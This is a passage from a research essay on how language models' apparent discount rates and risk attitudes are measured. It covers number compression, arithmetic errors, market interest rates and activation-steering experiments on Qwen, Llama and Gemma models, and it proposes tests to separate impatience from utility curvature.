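Logarithmic compression of amounts can produce strong apparent utility curvature or none, depending on how the model combines the numbers. If a model multiplied ln(1 + x) by the probability of winning x, it would value an even chance of $100 or nothing at only about $9. If it instead subtracted a penalty ct for a delay t from the logarithm of the amount, it would be indifferent between x now and y after the delay when ln x = ln y − ct. This is equivalent to x = ye^(−ct), which describes a chooser with linear utility and a constant discount rate.

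Compressed delays could look like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a model discounts exponentially, but applies the formula to ln(1 + at) instead of to the true delay t. The weight on a payment is then

e^(−c·ln(1 + at)) = (1 + at)^(−c)

With c = 1, this is exactly the hyperbolic discount function.

Cacioli's results do not show either of these happening. In comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger number was 5% bigger to 89% when it was three times as big. That fits logarithmic spacing, but Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. Llama compared numbers written in digits almost perfectly, so compressed spacing doesn't prevent it from telling $100 from $105. Both models performed at chance on durations, but those questions mixed units such as minutes and hours, and Cacioli did not run the planned single-unit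 version.

Cacioli also changed the model's activations. In an early layer of Llama, a push along the direction that encodes size affected comparisons about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In the late layer where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, the ratio was only about 1.2. The model therefore seems to make the comparison somewhere other than where the logarithmic pattern is clearest. None of the tasks involved choosing between sums of money, and the near risk neutrality of recent GPT models suggests that their choices are not based on compressed amounts.

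A simple test is to write the same delay in different units. Suppose a model reacts to the printed number n and weights a delayed payment by (1 + n)^(−0.158). It would treat $100 now as equal to $150 in "12 months", $112 in "1 year" and $254 in "365 days". A model that discounts the actual delay would give the same sum each time.

Switching from dollars to cents is a weaker test for amounts, because it leaves their ratio unchanged. A better test would be to tell the model that Dana has $10,000 and describe the same options in two ways, first as a choice between receiving $100 today or $150 in a year, and then as a choice between her balance rising to $10,100 today or to $10,150 in a year. The facts are the same, but on a logarithmic scale the two balances are almost indistinguishable.

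### Difficulty that looks like impatience

Even a chooser that reads every number correctly can make mistakes when combining them. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether such mistakes explain why people's discount rates fall with delay. They gave 500 people ordinary delay questions and versions of the same questions with no delay. Instead of $50 in 12 months, one of these versions offered $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time and paid immediately. That payment is worth $50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.60. Since nobody has to wait, any other valuation is a mistake.

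People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. If each shrinking step counts as a month, their yearly discounting fell by 4.8 percentage points for every additional year. It fell by 5.6 points in the questions with real delays, so the pattern was 86% as strong when there was no delay. People's answers to the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.34.

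A pull toward the middle is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the correct rate is 49% a year at every delay, with continuous compounding, and someone adjusts each correct value a quarter of the way toward half of the original sum. The answers would imply annual rates of 202% after one month, 54% after 12 months and 27% after 84.

Other experiments by Enke and colleagues support the same conclusion. They asked 645 people how sure they were of their answers and repeated some of the questions. In answers that were certain and consistent, discount rates declined only about a tenth as much as in the rest. Writing the payments or dates as algebraic expressions made people's discounting more hyperbolic. Enke and Graeber also report, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, that when an expert recommended more patience, people who doubted their answers took the advice twice as often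 as others. This suggests that their first answers were not firm preferences.

This evidence mostly concerns how discount rates change with delay. It does not show that people lack impatience, because the experimenters chose the 4% to match the average discounting in the delay questions.

The idea for the experiment came from Ryan Oprea's earlier work on risk. Enke and colleagues describe a parallel finding there: people respond too little to probabilities because they find it hard to combine them with prizes, and this produces the usual pattern of probability weighting. This could also explain why the Zurich students who distorted probabilities more had discount rates that fell more steeply, since students who found both calculations hard would show both patterns. However, the students' scores on a short reasoning test did not predict how steeply their discount rates fell, which is some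 evidence against this explanation.

Researchers could pair each delay or risk question they give a language model with a twin that requires similar arithmetic but involves no delay or risk. The twin of a delay question would offer a choice between $100 today and $150 reduced by 4% twelve times, also paid today. The twin of a gamble with a 25% chance of $100 would be a certain payment equal to the average amount in four boxes, one containing $100 and three empty. If the model's errors on the twins follow the same curve as its answers about delay or risk, the curve probably comes from the calculation.

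The test should be run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The newer models in *EconEvals* followed a stated interest rate almost perfectly, so they would probably value the twins correctly when they can reason. If their discount rates still fall with delay, something other than arithmetic errors must explain it, perhaps a fixed cost of waiting.

### Following the market interest rate

A model can also do the arithmetic correctly and reveal no time preference. Suppose Dana can save and borrow at 5% a year, and a model chooses for Dana between $100 now and $106 in a year. Dana should take the $106 even if short of money today, because Dana can borrow $100.95 now and repay the loan with the $106. If the later payment is only $104, Dana should take the $100 and save it, which gives $105 in a year.

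In general, with a market interest rate i, a competent adviser chooses y after t years over x now whenever

y > x(1 + i)^t

The rule contains neither the discount function nor r, so Dana's impatience affects how much Dana spends this year but not which payment is better. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, an earlier version of their paper, Enke, Graeber and Oprea note that researchers have questioned whether the discounting of money measures time preferences at all. The market rate is a strong reason to doubt that it does.

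Preferences matter again if borrowing costs more than saving pays. If Dana earns 4% on savings and pays 20% on loans, the adviser should choose the immediate payment when waiting earns less than 4%, and the later payment when waiting earns more than 20%. Between those rates, the best choice depends on how much Dana wants the money now.

Most of the methods in the earlier sections would record a 5% market rate as a 5% discount rate. A price list would show a switch at 5%. A convex time budget would produce all-or-nothing answers that change at the same rate, which looks like linear utility. The direct method's balancing month would also imply 5%. Because the methods agree, they would seem to strongly confirm a preference that doesn't exist. Joint estimation could give a worse answer. If the adviser were cautious about gambles, with r = 0.74, the correction would turn the 5% into a discount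 rate of 1.3%.

GPT-5's rate in *EconEvals* is about 5% at every delay. Either an adviser following a savings rate or a patient chooser with linear utility would produce this pattern, so the answers alone can't distinguish between them.

A researcher can test whether a model is following the market by changing the interest rate that Dana faces. In one prompt, Dana's bank would pay and charge 2% a year, and in another, 12%. If the model's measured rate rises from 2% to 12%, the model is following the market. If its measured rate stays at 5%, it is not. A rise from 3% to 8% is half the change in the bank's rate, so it would mean that the model is partly following the market.

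The model might simply copy any percentage in the prompt. A control version should therefore mention the same bank rate but say that Dana cannot open an account or borrow, and must spend each payment when it arrives. This makes the bank rate irrelevant, so if the model's answers still follow the rate, the prompt has failed to rule out saving and borrowing.

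## What horizon steering changes

Changing a prompt to make a model more patient can also change what the model infers the user wants. Activation steering leaves the prompt unchanged, and Mráz and Shenk used it to shift Qwen3-32B's choices about delayed money far in both directions. The shift could come from a change in impatience, utility curvature, or something else that separates short-term answers from long-term ones.

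### Building the vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), it carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer uses the list to compute new numbers and adds them to the existing ones. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the residual stream.

Mráz and Shenk wrote 500 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. One asks what to consider when planning an initiative, and the answers are "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They built the vector from 400 questions and kept 100 for testing. For each answer, they recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer and averaged it over the answer's tokens. They then subtracted one overall average from the other:

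d = (mean over long-term answers) − (mean over short-term answers)

Anything the two sets of answers have in common cancels out, so the vector contains whatever consistently differs between them, whether or not it has to do with time.

To steer the model, they scaled d to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the residual stream h at one layer:

h → h + α·d/|d|

A positive strength α pushes the model toward long-term answers, and a negative one pushes it toward short-term answers. The push acts on the last token of the prompt and on every token the model generates, with strengths from −128 to +128. In the tests on held-out questions, the residual stream had an average length of 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48, so the strongest pushes were large, at between 36% and 63% of the stream's average length.

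The token at which researchers record the activations also matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common alternative, in which the model answers "A" or "B" and the activation is recorded at that letter. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first recorded activations at a line break that follows every prompt, which gave a vector of length 2.62 that they describe as essentially noise. Recording at the last token of the answer instead gave a vector of length 30.30.

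### Steering Qwen3-32B

The vector can also classify answers by how far their activations lie along it. At the best layers, it correctly labelled 96% of the held-out answers as short-term or long-term. Its accuracy was 77% on 300 further questions whose answers avoid time words, such as a choice between containing the damage from a system failure and redesigning the system. Guessing would give 50%, so the vector captures more than time words, but the drop suggests that they are part of what it captures.

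Steering had its largest effect on the held-out questions at layer 44. The unsteered model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. Steering lowered that share to 34% at −128 and raised it to 93% at +128, a gap of 59 percentage points. On the questions without time words, the largest gap was 36.5 points. As a control, Mráz and Shenk used random vectors of the same length as the steering vector and at right angles to it. These never moved the choices by more than 5.6 points.

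The next test used questions about money, which the training questions had not covered. In each prompt, a user can take one sum now or another after a delay, and asks for an answer in a few words about which to choose. The later sum was 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 or 100 times the immediate one, and there were 12 delays, from one hour to ten years. With the eight scale factors described earlier, this makes 768 prompts for each steering setting. The model answered without step-by-step reasoning.

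For each delay, Mráz and Shenk estimated the indifference multiplier from the area of the grid in which the model took the immediate money. Let q1 to q8 be the shares of answers that took it at the eight ratios, and let w1 to w8 be the widths of the stretches of the logarithmic scale around those ratios. The estimate is

ln m* = w1q1 + w2q2 + … + w8q8

If the model always takes the immediate money at ratios up to 1.5, takes it half the time at 2, and never at higher ratios, m* is 2.34. m* is 1 for a model that always waits and 100 for one that never waits.

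The next table gives the results at layer 40, with the multiplier as a geometric mean over the 12 delays.

| Steering strength | Mean indifference multiplier | Answers choosing the later payment |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

On average, it took $267 later to match $100 now without steering, $834 with the short-term push and $112 with the long-term push. The effect was much larger at long delays. The multiplier with the short-term push (−128) was 4.9 times the multiplier with the long-term push (+128) at the median, and over 56 times at ten years. The true ten-year ratio may be even higher, because the model with the short-term push took the immediate money even when the later sum was 100 times larger.

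At all seven layers that Mráz and Shenk tested, the real vector's mean multiplier at −128 was between 4.55 and 14.46 times the one at +128. For random vectors, this ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69. Repeating the layer-40 test with some randomness in the model's answers gave similar multipliers of 7.84, 3.22 and 1.18.

Randomness can't be the main explanation for the impatience measured at −128. At that strength the model chose the later payment in 36% of answers, below the 50% expected from random choice, and never did so at a ten-year delay. Steering this strong might still make the answers more random, which the area formula would count as impatience. A model that flipped a coin on every prompt would get a multiplier of 10, compared with 2.67 for the unsteered model.

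Mráz and Shenk also tested the layer-40 vector on TravelPlanner, a set of 180 requests for multi-day itineraries, and measured how many common-sense checks the itineraries passed. Moderate long-term steering raised the pass rate, while short-term steering and the strongest long-term steering (+128) lowered it. They suggest that the model's text starts to become less coherent at +128. The money result for long-term steering also comes from that strength, so it may partly reflect damage to the model.

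### Steering a smaller Qwen model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues built their vector for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 300 pairs of answers without time words. They recorded the activations at layer 26, where a classifier could separate short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy. But adding the vector at that layer had little effect, and it worked best at layers 19 to 22.

The main measure was the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer, on 20 held-out questions. The strongest setting raised it from 0.17 to 1.39, so the per-token likelihood of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4.

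The researchers also steered the model on 13 open-ended prompts, such as a request for advice on a major organizational challenge. The model wrote about resilience and redesign under long-term steering, and about urgency and immediate steps under short-term steering. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term. At layers 19 to 22, the strongest long-term steering raised the score by 2.2 to 2.7 points, and the strongest short-term steering lowered it by 2.9 to 5.7. Claude's grading instructions included looking for time-related keywords, so part of this shift may only be vocabulary. At a steering strength of 60, the output became incoherent.

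Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not repeat their money questions under steering, so only the larger model's results bear on discount rates.

### Impatience or curvature?

The money grid can't show which of the two moved, because at each delay it gives only ln m(t), which equals −ln D(t)/(1−r).

It is still possible to ask how far each would have to move on its own. The geometric mean of the multipliers is an average of ln m(t), so the formula also applies to the averages at layer 40. Assume that the unsteered model has r = 0.5. If only curvature changed, then

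1 − r = 0.5 × ln 2.67/ln m

where m is the steered multiplier. The table compares this with the case in which only impatience changed. Its last two rows give the sure sum that the model would value as much as an even chance of $100 or nothing, assuming that the same r governs gambles.

| | −128 | Unsteered | +128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean multiplier | 8.34 | 2.67 | 1.12 |
| r, if only curvature changed | 0.77 | 0.5 | −3.3 |
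| Average discount weight, if only impatience changed | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Value of the gamble, if only curvature changed | $5 | $25 | $85 |
| Value of the gamble, if only impatience changed | $25 | $25 | $25 |

Curvature alone could explain the short-term shift, since the r it requires, 0.77, is close to the Danish estimate of 0.74. But it could hardly explain the long-term shift, which would require a model risk-seeking enough to turn down a sure $84 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. Impatience alone can explain both shifts with ordinary discount weights.

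The unsteered r of 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it under these conditions. If unsteered utility is linear instead (r = 0), the required values of r are 0.54 and −7.7. The long-term shift would require convex utility unless the unsteered r were at least 0.88, and a model with that curvature would value a 50% chance of $100 at about 25 cents.

The choice of layer matters more. Mráz and Shenk report multipliers for every layer in their repeat with random sampling, and the unsteered value is always 3.22. The results are less clear when the same calculation is applied to every layer.

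| Layer | Multiplier at −128 | Multiplier at +128 | r needed at −128 | r needed at +128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.48 | 1.63 | 0.73 | −0.2 |
| 28 | 10.95 | 1.46 | 0.76 | −0.5 |
| 32 | 15.20 | 1.10 | 0.79 | −5.1 |
| 36 | 12.08 | 1.12 | 0.77 | −4.2 |
| 40 | 7.84 | 1.18 | 0.72 | −2.5 |
| 44 | 10.08 | 2.36 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 48 | 15.11 | 2.09 | 0.78 | 0.2 |

A change in curvature could explain both shifts without any convexity at layers 44 and 48, but not at layers 32 to 40, at least from a starting r of 0.5. The argument against curvature therefore applies only to long-term steering at some layers.

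The grid's limits affect these numbers less. The estimate of 100 at ten years under the short-term push is a lower bound. If the true multiplier there were 1,000, the mean at −128 would rise from 8.34 to about 10, and the required r from 0.77 to 0.79. The ratios are also far apart, so a model that switches anywhere between 10 and 100 gets an estimate of about 32. But long-term steering at layer 40 would avoid convex utility only if the true mean multiplier were 1.63 instead of 1.12.

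Power utility is a stronger assumption. If the model adds the offers to money the user already has, the scale factors no longer cancel out. Mráz and Shenk pooled all eight scale factors. Estimating a separate multiplier for each, with and without steering, would show whether the assumption holds.

### Two checks on the existing data

If steering changes only curvature, it multiplies the log of the multiplier, ln m(t), by the same factor at every delay. At layer 40, the factor for the short-term push is ln 8.34/ln 2.67, or 2.16. With that factor, an unsteered multiplier of 1.1 at a short delay would become 1.23, and one of 10 at a long delay would become 145. The large effects that Mráz and Shenk found at long delays are therefore not evidence against a change in curvature alone. A more useful test would compare the factors at different delays, excluding any delay where the estimate hits the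 limit of 100.

If the factor by which steering multiplies ln m(t) varied with delay, that would rule out a pure curvature change. Suppose the model discounts hyperbolically and steering raises the parameter a in 1/(1 + at) from 0.5 to 2. The factor would fall from 3.8 at one month to 1.7 at ten years. A constant factor would not prove that curvature changed, because under exponential discounting −ln D(t) is proportional to the delay, so a higher discount rate also multiplies ln m(t) by the same factor at every delay.

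The other check uses the one-hour delay, where neither impatience nor curvature should matter. At a yearly discount rate of 50%, a chooser with linear utility would want an extra half a cent to wait an hour for $100. With r = 0.77, it would want about two cents. If a steered model turns down $110 in an hour, it is probably reacting to the word "now". The immediate payment always came first in these prompts, so the model might also prefer whichever option comes first. A suspicion that the later payment won't arrive, however short the delay, or a special attraction to immediate money would have the same effect.

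A pull of this kind would raise the multiplier at every delay. The effect is concentrated at long delays, which suggests that the pull isn't the main cause. To measure the pull, a researcher could swap the options and delay both payments, so that neither option contains "now". Mráz and Shenk did not report either check on the existing data, but both need only a short calculation because they plot the multiplier for each delay.

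### What else the vector may carry

Mráz and Shenk warn that their short-term and long-term answers may also differ in urgency, abstraction, strategic scope and whether they react to problems or prevent them. They write that if those differences dominate, steering changes a broad style of answering rather than a separate time horizon. They take the money result as evidence that the vector at least partly represents time preference.

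That is reasonable, but urgency alone could have much the same effect. A model responding as if in a crisis might advise a user to take the cash now, whatever the model's discount rate, and might also become more cautious about gambles. Similarly, long-term steering could improve travel planning simply by making answers more systematic.

The differences between layers are another reason for doubt. Layer 44 had the largest effect on the held-out questions, but the long-term push lowered the money multiplier least there. At layer 40, the gap on the held-out questions was only 28 points, less than half the gap at layer 44, yet the long-term push lowered the multiplier almost to 1. If the vectors carried time preference and little else, one would expect the layers to rank more similarly on the two tests.

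Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to remove some of these confounds. They had two models score each pair of answers for differences in vocabulary, length, formality and sentiment, and they revised or discarded pairs that scored badly. But the pairs come from categories such as crisis versus foundation, survive versus thrive, and preserve versus transform, which contrast safety and ambition as much as time. The researchers acknowledge that their vector may capture features that only correlate with time preference, and they leave its interaction with risk and urgency to later work.

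One remedy is to build the vector from answers that differ only in date, such as repairing a roof this month or in ten years. Another is to build a separate urgency vector from answers that share a date but differ in urgency, and remove its direction from the horizon vector before steering. If steering then changed the money multiplier much less, urgency would explain much of the original effect.

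### Lottery choices under steering

None of the steering studies discussed here measured lottery choices while steering a model's time horizon, though several did so while steering its attitude to risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) used Gemma-2-9B and four well-known gambles, and Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*.

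In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) come closest to a joint test. They built one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, and applied both to the same simulated job search. Each day, the model collects an unemployment benefit and sees a wage offer drawn at random from a known distribution. It can accept the wage permanently or wait for a better one, with some chance each day that the simulation ends. The lowest wage it accepts gives an estimate of its daily discount factor.

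Both vectors changed the choices of some models but not others, and Cook and colleagues found no material difference in their effectiveness. The task could hardly have distinguished them, because waiting for a better offer is both a delay and a gamble, and the calculation of the discount factor assumes that the model is risk-neutral. Suppose the benefit is $50 a day, offers are equally likely to be $100 or $200, and the search can continue indefinitely. A searcher with a discount factor of 0.8 would accept any wage above $150 if its utility were linear, and any wage above $139 if it had square-root utility. In the second case, the risk-neutral calculation would give a discount factor of 0.74 instead of 0.8.

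Fan and colleagues' lottery, a choice between a sure 50 tokens and an even chance of n tokens, with n between 10 and 180, would be easy to run under horizon steering. If steering changes only impatience, the n at which the model starts to gamble should stay the same. If it changes only curvature, starting from r = 0.5, that n should move from 200 to about 1,000 under the short-term push at layer 40 and to 59 under the long-term push. The prizes would therefore have to go well above 180.

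A null result would not rule out a change in curvature, because curvature over time can differ from curvature under risk. Running the choice between early and late monthly payments under steering avoids this problem, because a change in impatience would move the balancing month and a change in curvature alone would not.

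## What risk steering does to measured patience

Researchers can also steer the other way, by pushing a model toward or away from risk and then asking it about delayed money. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) found that pushing models toward risk seeking lowered their discount rates and pushing them toward risk aversion raised them. They conclude that one internal dimension governs both traits. But a change in the curvature of the utility function alone would give the same result, even if impatience stayed the same.

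### The risk axis

Leng and Nguyen first asked several current models about gambles, delayed payments and the dictator game, in which a player divides money with a stranger. They then used prompts that draw out risk-averse or risk-seeking answers to train a sparse linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a few of the model's activations. The weights define a direction they call the risk axis. A model's position along this axis predicted its choices between lotteries.

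Next they shifted the activations slightly along the axis without changing the questions. Lottery choices moved in the intended direction, and discount rates moved with them. Allocations in the dictator game changed only a little, and the amount varied by model.

Leng and Nguyen published these results as a one-page abstract, and Leng (2026) summarized them again in an abstract for a talk in January 2026. Neither abstract gives the names of the models, the size of the effects or the utility function behind the discount rates. The utility function matters most because, if the rates were calculated assuming linear utility, as nearly all published rates for language models are, they will change whenever the curvature of the utility function changes.

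### Curvature, doubt or a shared representation

Suppose a model has r = 0.3 and a discount rate of 11%. It is indifferent between $100 now and $116 in a year, so a calculation that assumes linear utility gives a rate of 16%. If steering raises r to 0.6 and leaves D(t) unchanged, the $116 rises to $130 and the measured rate rises to 30%. If steering lowers r to zero, the measured rate falls to 11%. Both changes are in the direction that Leng and Nguyen report.

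The sign of the effect doesn't depend on the power function. *Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2024) proves that under discounted expected utility, more curvature shifts choices toward safer lotteries and earlier payments, while more impatience affects only choices that involve time. In its example, two people each already have $100. The first has r = 0.95 and a discount rate of 9.9%, and the second has linear utility and a discount rate of 11.1%. Offered $71.50 now or $80 in a year, only the first takes the $71.50, even though that person is more patient.

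Existing answers could test this explanation. Let C be the sure sum that a model values as much as an even chance of $100 or nothing. With power utility, ln(100/C) = ln 2/(1−r), and dividing the formula for the indifference multiplier by this gives

ln m(t)/ln(100/C) = −ln D(t)/ln 2

The curvature coefficient cancels out, so if steering changes only r, the ratio on the left will be the same at every steering strength. In the example, raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers C from $37 to $18, and the ratio for a one-year delay stays at 0.15. If the later sum had risen to $142 instead of $130, the ratio would be 0.20, which means a discount rate of 15%. The calculation needs only lottery and delay answers at each strength, but it assumes that the same curvature applies to both and that the model doesn't distort probabilities.

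The result could also come from doubt about whether the later payment will arrive, unless the prompt guarantees it. If a model assigns a 5% chance to not being paid, steering it to be more risk-averse will make it less willing to wait, even if its patience hasn't changed. Steering could also increase the model's estimate of that chance.

Leng and Nguyen prefer a third explanation, that models have learned a relationship between risk and patience instead of storing each trait separately. Steering a model along the risk axis would then change D(t) as well as its lottery choices. The first explanation also links gambles and delayed payments, but only because the model uses the same function u to value money in both. Steering that changed only u would leave the model just as patient as before when choosing between equal payments on different dates.

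The weak effect on the dictator game does little to distinguish between these explanations. Leng and Nguyen take it as a sign that models represent social preferences largely separately. But a model that already gives away nearly half has little room to respond to a change in curvature. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4% on average. If a model reached that figure by maximizing a weighted sum of the two players' utilities with r = 0.3, raising r to 0.6 would increase its giving only to 48.2%.

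### Steering the perception of risk

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, by Jian-Qiao Zhu, Haijiang Yan and Thomas Griffiths, gives some reason to take doubt seriously. They steered both Gemma-2-9B's choices between gambles and its judgments of how risky various activities are, though they did not test choices about delayed money.

To build their vector, they had the model choose repeatedly between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. The chosen gamble stayed, and a new one with random probabilities replaced the other. They assumed that the model picks a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

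π(z′)/(π(z) + π(z′))

where π measures how much the model likes each gamble. Over many rounds, a gamble then survives in proportion to π, so the survivors of 3,000 choices form a map of the model's preferences. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths recorded the model's activations as it considered each gamble and used a regression to find the weighted combination that best predicted the map. The regression weights became the steering vector.

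The researchers tested the steering vector on four gambles. Two offered gains: an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5. The other two were the same gambles with losses instead of gains. The model took more risks when they added the vector and became more cautious when they subtracted it. A second vector, built from the most the model would pay for each gamble, also worked. A third, built from the difference between words like "danger" and words like "safety", had little effect.

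The vectors also changed how the model rated 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping and trusting a stranger with personal information. Steering the final layer toward risk seeking made the model more likely to complete sentences about these risks with phrases such as "slightly risky". So risk steering can change how dangerous the model rates something, as well as how much it avoids danger. A model that gives lower danger ratings in general might also rate a payment as less likely to fall through, though nobody has tested this.

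One way to test this is to compare the effects of steering at different layers. Steering affected ratings most at an earlier layer than it affected choices (layer 8 versus layer 39 for the main vector). If steering changed delay choices most in the early layers, that would point toward perceived risk, whereas a larger effect in the late layers would make curvature or impatience more likely.

### Are people different?

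Leng and Nguyen contrast their result with findings in humans, saying that more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. Studies of people disagree on this, and their findings depend heavily on whether the researchers corrected the discount rates for utility curvature.

Lopez-Guzman and colleagues measured risk aversion and impatience in 39 people from the general community in New York. When they assumed linear utility, the more risk-averse participants looked more impatient, with a correlation of 0.45 between risk aversion and the discount parameter. When they used each person's lottery choices to correct that person's discounting, the correlation fell to 0.02. Ferecatu and Önçüler (2016), in *Heterogeneous risk and time preferences*, gave scaled-down versions of the Danish price lists to 87 students at a French business school. The correlation was 0.16 with linear utility, too small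 to distinguish from zero. After joint estimation it was −0.42, meaning that the more risk-averse students were more patient.

Ferecatu and Önçüler also sorted 85 of the students into three groups. For each group, the last column of the table shows the rate that a linear calculation would give, based on the group's average r and discount rate. This assumes a one-year wait for €300 and the study's background consumption of €12.

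| Students | Average r | Corrected discount rate | Rate if utility were linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.10 | 19% | 18% |
| 28 | 0.42 | 17% | 27% |
| 43 | 0.79 | 11% | 29% |

The most risk-averse group is the most patient after discount rates are corrected for risk aversion, but would look the least patient without that correction. If Leng and Nguyen's discount rates assume linear utility, they should be compared with uncorrected human rates, and in that comparison the models don't look unusual.

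The corrected human results aren't consistent either. According to Ferecatu and Önçüler's review, Andersen and colleagues found a small positive correlation between risk aversion and corrected discount rates in Denmark. Abdellaoui and colleagues found a small negative correlation in one experiment and none in another. *Is it All Connected?*, which compares many kinds of economic behaviour in the same people, reports a link between risk aversion and discounting and suggests that the curvature of utility helps explain both.

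Correcting for risk aversion can even create the pattern that Leng and Nguyen describe. Suppose two people both discount at 25% and have linear utility over time, but their gambles imply r = 0.2 for one and r = 0.8 for the other. Joint estimation, ignoring background consumption, would give them discount rates of 20% and 5%. The more cautious person would look much more patient, although both are equally patient. The Sydney and San Diego experiments found nearly linear utility over time, so this could well have happened with the French students. Errors in measuring r have a similar effect, because overestimating r makes the corrected rate too low.

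Better estimates wouldn't solve another problem with the comparison. A correlation across people describes how individuals differ, while steering changes one model without changing its training. Cautious people might be patient because of their age, income or upbringing, and making one of them more cautious could still make that person less willing to wait. The correlation between r and corrected discount rates across many unsteered models would be a closer match to the human data.

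### A crossed steering test

Testing the three explanations requires applying a risk vector, a horizon vector and random vectors to the same questions in the same model. Qwen3-32B would be a good candidate because Mráz and Shenk have already built a horizon vector that strongly affects its choices about money.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on generosity. They built a steering vector from the difference between generous and selfish play in the dictator game, then applied it to other games and to risk and time tasks. In a trust game, an investor hands over money that grows, and the partner decides how much to return. Steering toward generosity raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of the available money, and steering toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. These shifts could reflect changes in generosity or in willingness to take risks, since the investor is also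 gambling on the partner. Asking lottery questions under the same steering helps to tell the two apart, and can likewise help to separate risk aversion from impatience.

The crossed test would use three kinds of question:

- Lotteries with a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of the higher prize. In half of them the lower prize should be above zero, to separate curvature from probability weighting.
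- Price lists with delays from one month to ten years, with and without a statement that a bank guarantees both payments.
- The direct method, with guaranteed monthly payments over 20 years, in which the value of money cancels.

The next table gives the predictions for a model that starts with r = 0.3 and an 11% discount rate. If a payment due in a year isn't guaranteed, the model assigns a 5% chance to it not arriving. Before steering, the model values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $37. Steering toward risk aversion lowers that to $18 in every steered row, so this gamble alone couldn't distinguish the steered rows from one another.

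| What steering changes | Value of an even chance of $100 or $50 | Sum in a year that matches $100 now, no guarantee | Same, with guarantee | Balancing month, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unsteered) | $74 | $125 | $116 | 66 |
| Curvature for gambles and delays (r = 0.6) | $72 | $148 | $130 | 66 |
| Curvature for gambles only (r = 0.6) | $72 | $132 | $116 | 66 |
| Probability weighting, w(p) = p^1.75 | $64 | $132 | $116 | 66 |
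| Curvature and impatience (r = 0.6, rate 15%) | $72 | $161 | $142 | 54 |

Every steered row shows a higher sum without a guarantee, so each could explain what Leng and Nguyen found. In the third and fourth rows, the effect comes entirely from doubt and disappears when the model believes the guarantee. If steering instead made the model more suspicious, the guarantee would remove that effect too. The balancing month moves only if impatience changes, so a shift from month 66 to month 54 would be good evidence for the shared representation that Leng and Nguyen propose.

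The horizon vector provides a second test of their view. If risk and patience share a representation, pushing the model toward short-term answers should make it more cautious about lotteries as well as move its balancing month. If the risk vector changes the balancing month but the horizon vector doesn't change choices between lotteries, that would suggest that risk attitude influences patience but not the reverse.

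Steering with random vectors shows how much any vector the same size as the risk vector would disturb the answers. In Mráz and Shenk's experiment, the effect of random vectors had no consistent direction across layers, so a single random vector could suggest an effect of either sign. Twenty would give a reasonable idea of the spread of effects.

### Building and separating the vectors

The answer pairs used to build the risk vector should contrast gambles that pay out immediately, and the pairs for the horizon vector should contrast certain outcomes on different dates. A risk-averse answer such as "take the money now, while it's certain" also expresses a preference for earlier money, so using it would put some of the horizon vector into the risk vector.

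The kind of risk the answers are about also matters. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models on lotteries, personality-style surveys and dilemmas people had written about their own lives, such as whether to start a new career. Survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not. They found much the same in people, whose survey answers predicted the kind of advice they preferred. So a vector from cautious life advice might have little effect on lottery choices, and vice versa. Since the delay questions concern sums of money, the main risk vector should come from lotteries, with an advice-based vector as a second version.

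Even careful pairs may leave some overlap. Let a be the risk vector and b the horizon vector, both scaled to length 1. Their overlap is the cosine a·b, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in size, so a cosine of 0.3 would be far more than chance. The researcher can remove the overlap from the risk vector by computing

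a′ = a − (a·b)b

and scaling a′ back to length 1. Suppose the original risk vector moves the balancing month from 66 to 54. If a′ leaves it at 66 but still changes the lottery choices, the part in common with the horizon vector caused the change in patience. The researcher should also remove the risk direction from the horizon vector and repeat the lotteries.

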